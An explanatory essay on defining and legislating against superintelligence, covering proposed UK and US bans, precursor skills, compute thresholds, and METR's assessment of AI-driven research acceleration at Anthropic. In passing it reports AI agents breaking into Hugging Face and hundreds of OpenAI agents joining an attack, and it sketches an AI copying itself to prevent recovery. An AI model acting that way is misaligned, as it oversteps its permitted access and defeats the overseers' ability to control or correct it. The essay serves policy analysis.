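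Teams of agents are the hardest case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together, and a much larger team might outdo any organisation even if no member were unusually capable. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which doesn't settle whether a thousand cooperating agents are one system or a thousand. A court that examined them one at a time could find each one legal. The 2025 statement also leaves open whether cooperating agents count as one system. A law aimed at collectively superhuman AI would need to cover systems that act together, whoever owns them. Limits on training don't do this, because copying a model requires no further training.

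### Why the drafters added precursors

A prosecutor could not safely prove that a system can disempower humanity by letting it try, and would have to rely on tests, which can miss abilities. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* therefore argues that a ban defined by the worst outcome would take effect too late, and that the law should impose liability for risky precursors, with clear thresholds, whether or not anyone intended harm. The post says health and safety law and export controls already work this way.

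The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Hunt's examples, combines both approaches. It covers toxic chemicals according to why someone holds them, so it also covers newly invented poisons. It also lists particular chemicals that inspectors can look for, including ingredients for making weapons. Drafters of AI bills have tried something similar by banning superintelligence and listing warning signs.

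ControlAI's draft has three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs. The minister must include computing power, and large suppliers would have to keep a register of who uses it and for what.
- **Skills** are abilities that indicate a system is getting close. The minister must include breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons.
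- **Accelerants** are scientific goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The one the minister must include is automated AI research.

The skills count only if the AI can use them independently, meaning that people at most rubber-stamp its decisions or carry out its instructions. The bar for manipulation is higher, because the AI must be able to get people to do seriously harmful things, and the nature of the action must not materially limit that ability. The persuasion experiments give no sign that today's models can do this, but some models can already break into computers without help.

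The draft's rules on precursors extend the ban to much less capable models. Training designed to materially improve one of these skills counts as helping to develop a superintelligence. A developer could therefore face life imprisonment for deliberately making a model much better at breaking into computers, even if the model was nowhere near able to defeat the authorities. A beneficial purpose would be no defence, which could be a serious problem for companies that want AI to find security flaws before criminals do. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and would normally have to order the model's destruction.

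The draft is more flexible about research, forbidding automated AI research only when the AI sets or materially influences the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code could comply by having people approve the plans in advance. Their approval might be a weak safeguard if the AI understood the plans far better than they did, but inspectors could at least check whether it was given.

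S. 5493 is stricter in this respect. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits.

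So the American bill prohibits a system for what it can do, while the British draft's rule on research prohibits an activity. This changes the answer for all three systems. The American bill would ban a frontier model that can automate research, even if its owner used it only to answer letters. It would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face because of their hacking skills, whether or not they were one system. It could even cover a specialised biology program if the program made biological weapons easier to design.

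The American bills also draw the line by the amount of computing used in training. S. 5493 would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until the new department had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell them. This is the clearest threshold in any of the texts, because developers can count operations before training begins. It is also low, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023.

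A fixed amount of computing power becomes a worse guide to an AI's ability as training methods improve. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 50 times the limit in S. 5493. If the efficiency of algorithms keeps tripling each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it has, in under four years developers could match that run's result with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The department would have to lower the limit repeatedly or rely more on the precursors. Neither computing power nor hacking skill marks the point where AI becomes different in kind, so these bills replace the single threshold in their titles with several lower ones.

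### What critics and sponsors say

Schlangen's main objection is that S. 5493 would make today's AI illegal. The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, wrote in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

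The objection is correct about the text as Schlangen describes it, and it shows that the bill's title is misleading. It is less damaging to the policy, because the sponsors openly want to pause current development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the companies are already losing control of their systems and cites the July incident as evidence. The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay work if it got ahead of their safeguards, and argue that the bill would hold them to those promises.

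Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Under the sponsors' plan, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by making it worse at hacking. But the bill would ban possessing a system with a listed trait, so companies would have little chance to do this unless the law gave them time. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, and nobody knows how much hacking ability a developer could remove without making the model worse at programming.

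Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the ban would sacrifice medical advances, scientific research and lower costs for families because of risks that are mostly speculative. His objection doesn't separate the benefits of today's AI from those of superintelligence. Today's AI has real benefits, which the pause and the precursor rules could reduce, but the benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers because nobody has built it.

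Castro also argues that China would not stop, so a ban would give it the lead without removing the risk. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would begin immediately, whatever China did. If the sponsors are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a country would not benefit from building one first. But it could still gain a military advantage from less capable systems, many of which the pause covers.

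Casar replied to those who prefer voluntary commitments that letting companies decide how much risk to take "is not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the ban at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, asking instead for a "more measured approach".

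In Britain, Tarassenko told the Lords that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general AI, including whether companies should have to open their models to government safety tests. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate while Donald Trump was president. Ministers have objected that the meaning of superintelligence is disputed. The definition in Sobel's bill partly meets this objection, because a court could apply it without deciding what intelligence is. But the court would still have to judge what an AI could do to the armed forces in a conflict that had not happened.

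### A new official name, and the state of the bills

In the United States, the word has also come to mean AI in general. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

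The order therefore doesn't change what S. 5493 would ban, but it makes a named threshold less useful for diplomacy, which was one of the main reasons to have one. An American official who followed the order would use the same name for a spam filter and a machine able to overthrow governments, so negotiators would have to describe the banned systems by what they can do.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti thought S. 5493 was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless that Congress passes them, both American bills will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

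Sobel's bill is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that these very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must keep control of AI. But he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

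In November, Casar proposed a narrower target, telling the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which Reason reports uses the term once without defining it. The bill's first precursor comes closest to a definition, and a court applying it would have to decide how much AI must speed up AI research to have "greatly" accelerated it.

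## Anthropic's research-speed threshold: a line drawn at a measured ability

Unlike S. 5493, Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold for how much AI accelerates AI research. The company plans stronger safeguards if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, whether or not any of its models counts as a superintelligence. This kind of rule is the main alternative to a threshold at superintelligence, because people can act when one ability or rate of change reaches a set level.

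Anthropic chose AI research because faster research could very quickly bring models to the policy's separate thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

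- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall abilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
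- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling the rate is much harder than making each researcher twice as productive.

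The threshold's wording has changed several times. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the policy two weeks later, and in April it clarified that "double" referred to progress, not researchers' productivity.

Outside reviewers at METR (2026) also concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to show much. The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the work itself.

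### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

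METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were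 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

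METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On that guess, a 1.9-fold pace would be about 1.2-fold without AI's help. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

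This is still a much better measurement than anyone could make of "smarter than all of humanity", because it has a number, a baseline and an outside body that has seen the data. But the error is large compared with the distance to the threshold. If a speed camera had the same relative error, a reading of 95 in a 100 zone could mean anything from 75 to 140. The benchmarks also have less room left for better models to score higher, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to less clearly defined work.

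### Met by expectation

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about where the research is heading.

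Counting expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards.

The drawback is that an expectation is much harder to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Here the company erred towards caution, but another company could use the same freedom to expect nothing worrying. Specialists also disagree about what the existing data show. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed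 it by mid-July.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that until February 2026 the policy had a trigger for stopping training unless Anthropic could be certain of safety. The company dropped it partly because it did not want to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. At the research threshold, Anthropic now commits to pursue goals in its public safety plan, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that no model has acquired dangerous goals, but doesn't promise to meet them alone.

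### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress means researchers are working about ten times as fast. In the policy's example, progress rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year. If computing power still triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. That means improving methods three times as fast, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup.

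Better methods require experiments as well as researchers. In a standard economic model where the two matter equally, speeding up the discovery of methods by a factor *a* without more computing power for experiments requires *a*² times the labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12.

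The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold acceleration would need about 5 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With a weight of 0.3, it would need about 39 times as much. The staff reports don't strongly confirm the result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises an earlier survey for mostly recording impressions that aren't clearly tied to any particular measure of speed. Cotra's main point, that a doubling of progress is a late sign, still holds under all these assumptions, because researchers must already be several times faster by the time it appears.

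### The case against waiting for one moment

Anthropic's threshold and a ban on superintelligence each single out one point on a continuous path. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead uses a grid that rates the performance of narrow and general systems separately. The levels run from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled adult, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", which means better than everyone. A program can therefore be superhuman in one field while general AI is still at the lowest level.

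They rate autonomy separately, on a scale from a tool that a person directs to an agent that acts alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use a very capable system as a tool. The risks therefore change at several points, and depend on how people use a system as well as on how capable it is. But the top level compares AI with individuals, so the grid has no separate place for AI that outperforms large organisations.

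Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes superhuman abilities without any single superintelligent agent. Companies would develop many services, such as translation, engineering design and medical diagnosis, each with a limited task. Some services would develop new services, so AI could accelerate AI research without any system that had broad, long-term goals. Together, the services might outdo humanity at nearly everything, yet a law that applied only once a single machine surpassed humanity might never take effect.

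Control looks easier in Drexler's picture, because people could stop or replace one service at a time and use some services to check others. But companies now also build agents that work for hours or days, since customers want to hand over whole jobs. Keeping services separate takes continuing effort. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack even though they were supposed to be separate systems with limited tasks.

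AI can be much better at some tasks than others, and it also needs only some abilities to cause serious harm. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If events moved ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Such rapid progress could bring new weapons, give small groups the means to seize power and force decisions about the moral status of digital minds. Many of these problems would arrive before superintelligence, so people could not leave them for a friendly superintelligence to solve.

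Other critics call superintelligence a distraction from the effects of present AI or think it is out of the labs' reach. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in September 2026. In a 2025 New Yorker essay, he had argued that the gains from building larger models were fading and that companies were relying on refinements to existing ones. METR's caveats give this view some support. The measured acceleration is in one company, on tasks with clear answers, and is smaller when other developers' models are included. Today's models also fail at most ordinary freelance projects.

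Evidence since the New Yorker essay counts against the larger claim that progress was levelling off. AI has proved famous conjectures, and its success rate on the same freelance projects has risen sharply. This doesn't show that the labs will reach superintelligence, but it makes it hard to defend a confident prediction that they can't. The charge of distraction is partly a question of priorities. Many useful measures, such as outside testing and better computer security, help against both present and later harms.

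### Smooth growth can still overtake a defence

Smooth growth can still have a sudden effect if defences improve more slowly. Suppose AI's ability to attack computer systems starts at 1 and doubles every year, while defences start at 20 and gain 10 a year. An attack succeeds once it is stronger than the defences.

| Year | Attack | Defence | Which is stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | Defence |
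| 2 | 4 | 40 | Defence |
| 4 | 16 | 60 | Defence |
| 5 | 32 | 70 | Defence |
| 6 | 64 | 80 | Defence |
| 7 | 128 | 90 | Attack |

The attack grows by the same factor every year, but the outcome changes after about 6.4 years, when the attack overtakes the defence. In year 5, the defence is still more than twice as strong, and a government could easily conclude that it was safe. Doubling the defence's yearly improvement, from 10 to 20, delays the crossing by only one year. If AI progresses at double the rate in Anthropic's sense, so that the attack quadruples each year, the crossing comes after about 2.8 years.

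The example partly assumes its conclusion, because a quantity that keeps doubling always overtakes one that grows by a fixed amount. If defenders also used AI and their strength doubled every year, the attack would never catch up.

People can still restore computers after an attack and repair the flaws, so a crossing isn't necessarily a point of no return. It becomes one if the AI can use its success to prevent recovery, for example by copying itself widely or disabling the people who would respond. So smooth growth doesn't guarantee safety, but that doesn't mean there is one date after which control is impossible.

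### Sudden or gradual?

Recursive self-improvement could make ability itself rise suddenly if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI's ability takes 12 months to double. If each further doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold increase, take a little over three years. If each takes 30 per cent more time, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, ten doublings take about 43 years.

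Yudkowsky and other researchers at MIRI have long expected the time between improvements to shrink quickly. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a little less drastic forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026), which gives at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

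Others expect a more gradual rise. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before AI can transform the economy, slightly worse AI will already have changed it a great deal. He expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one. Even this would be extremely fast and could leave governments very little time. An economy that grows 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

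According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI 2027's faster forecast assumes that strong programming agents will become researchers with a better understanding of experiments. Experiments also need computing power, which AI cannot increase just by thinking faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, records disagreement among experts about how likely rapid acceleration is. Some observers regard AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

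METR's assessment is evidence against that last view, since ordinary tools have rarely doubled a field's pace within a year or so. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and one increase in pace can't show whether another will follow. Cotra's calculation also makes further acceleration harder, because AI has to provide more and more labour just to keep progress at its new speed. The next few generations of models should be more informative, if outsiders see the data.

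### A ban or a wait of 60 to 90 days

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei called for slower progress in an essay of 12 September, partway through METR's work at Anthropic. In November, Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

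The wait applies to the step that makes recursive self-improvement possible. If a generation of models takes six months, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to at most nine months. If AI cut the work to one month, the cycle would take up to four months, allowing about three generations a year instead of twelve. So the rule would slow progress fairly little while it was gradual and most if it became sudden.

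A wait gives people time, but it doesn't give them a way to control the AI. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, so 90 days is about enough for one careful outside review. METR's review left open whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold. If evaluators found a serious problem, the government would have to use its power to block training, because the wait would soon end. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

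The permanent ban and immediate pause in S. 5493 make more sense if nobody can learn to control such a system in time, because 90 days of testing would then only postpone the loss of control. A 90-day wait for testing makes more sense if testing can find dangers and developers can fix them, and it lets more of AI's benefits continue than a ban or pause would. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Both approaches need governments to impose binding rules on every leading company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.
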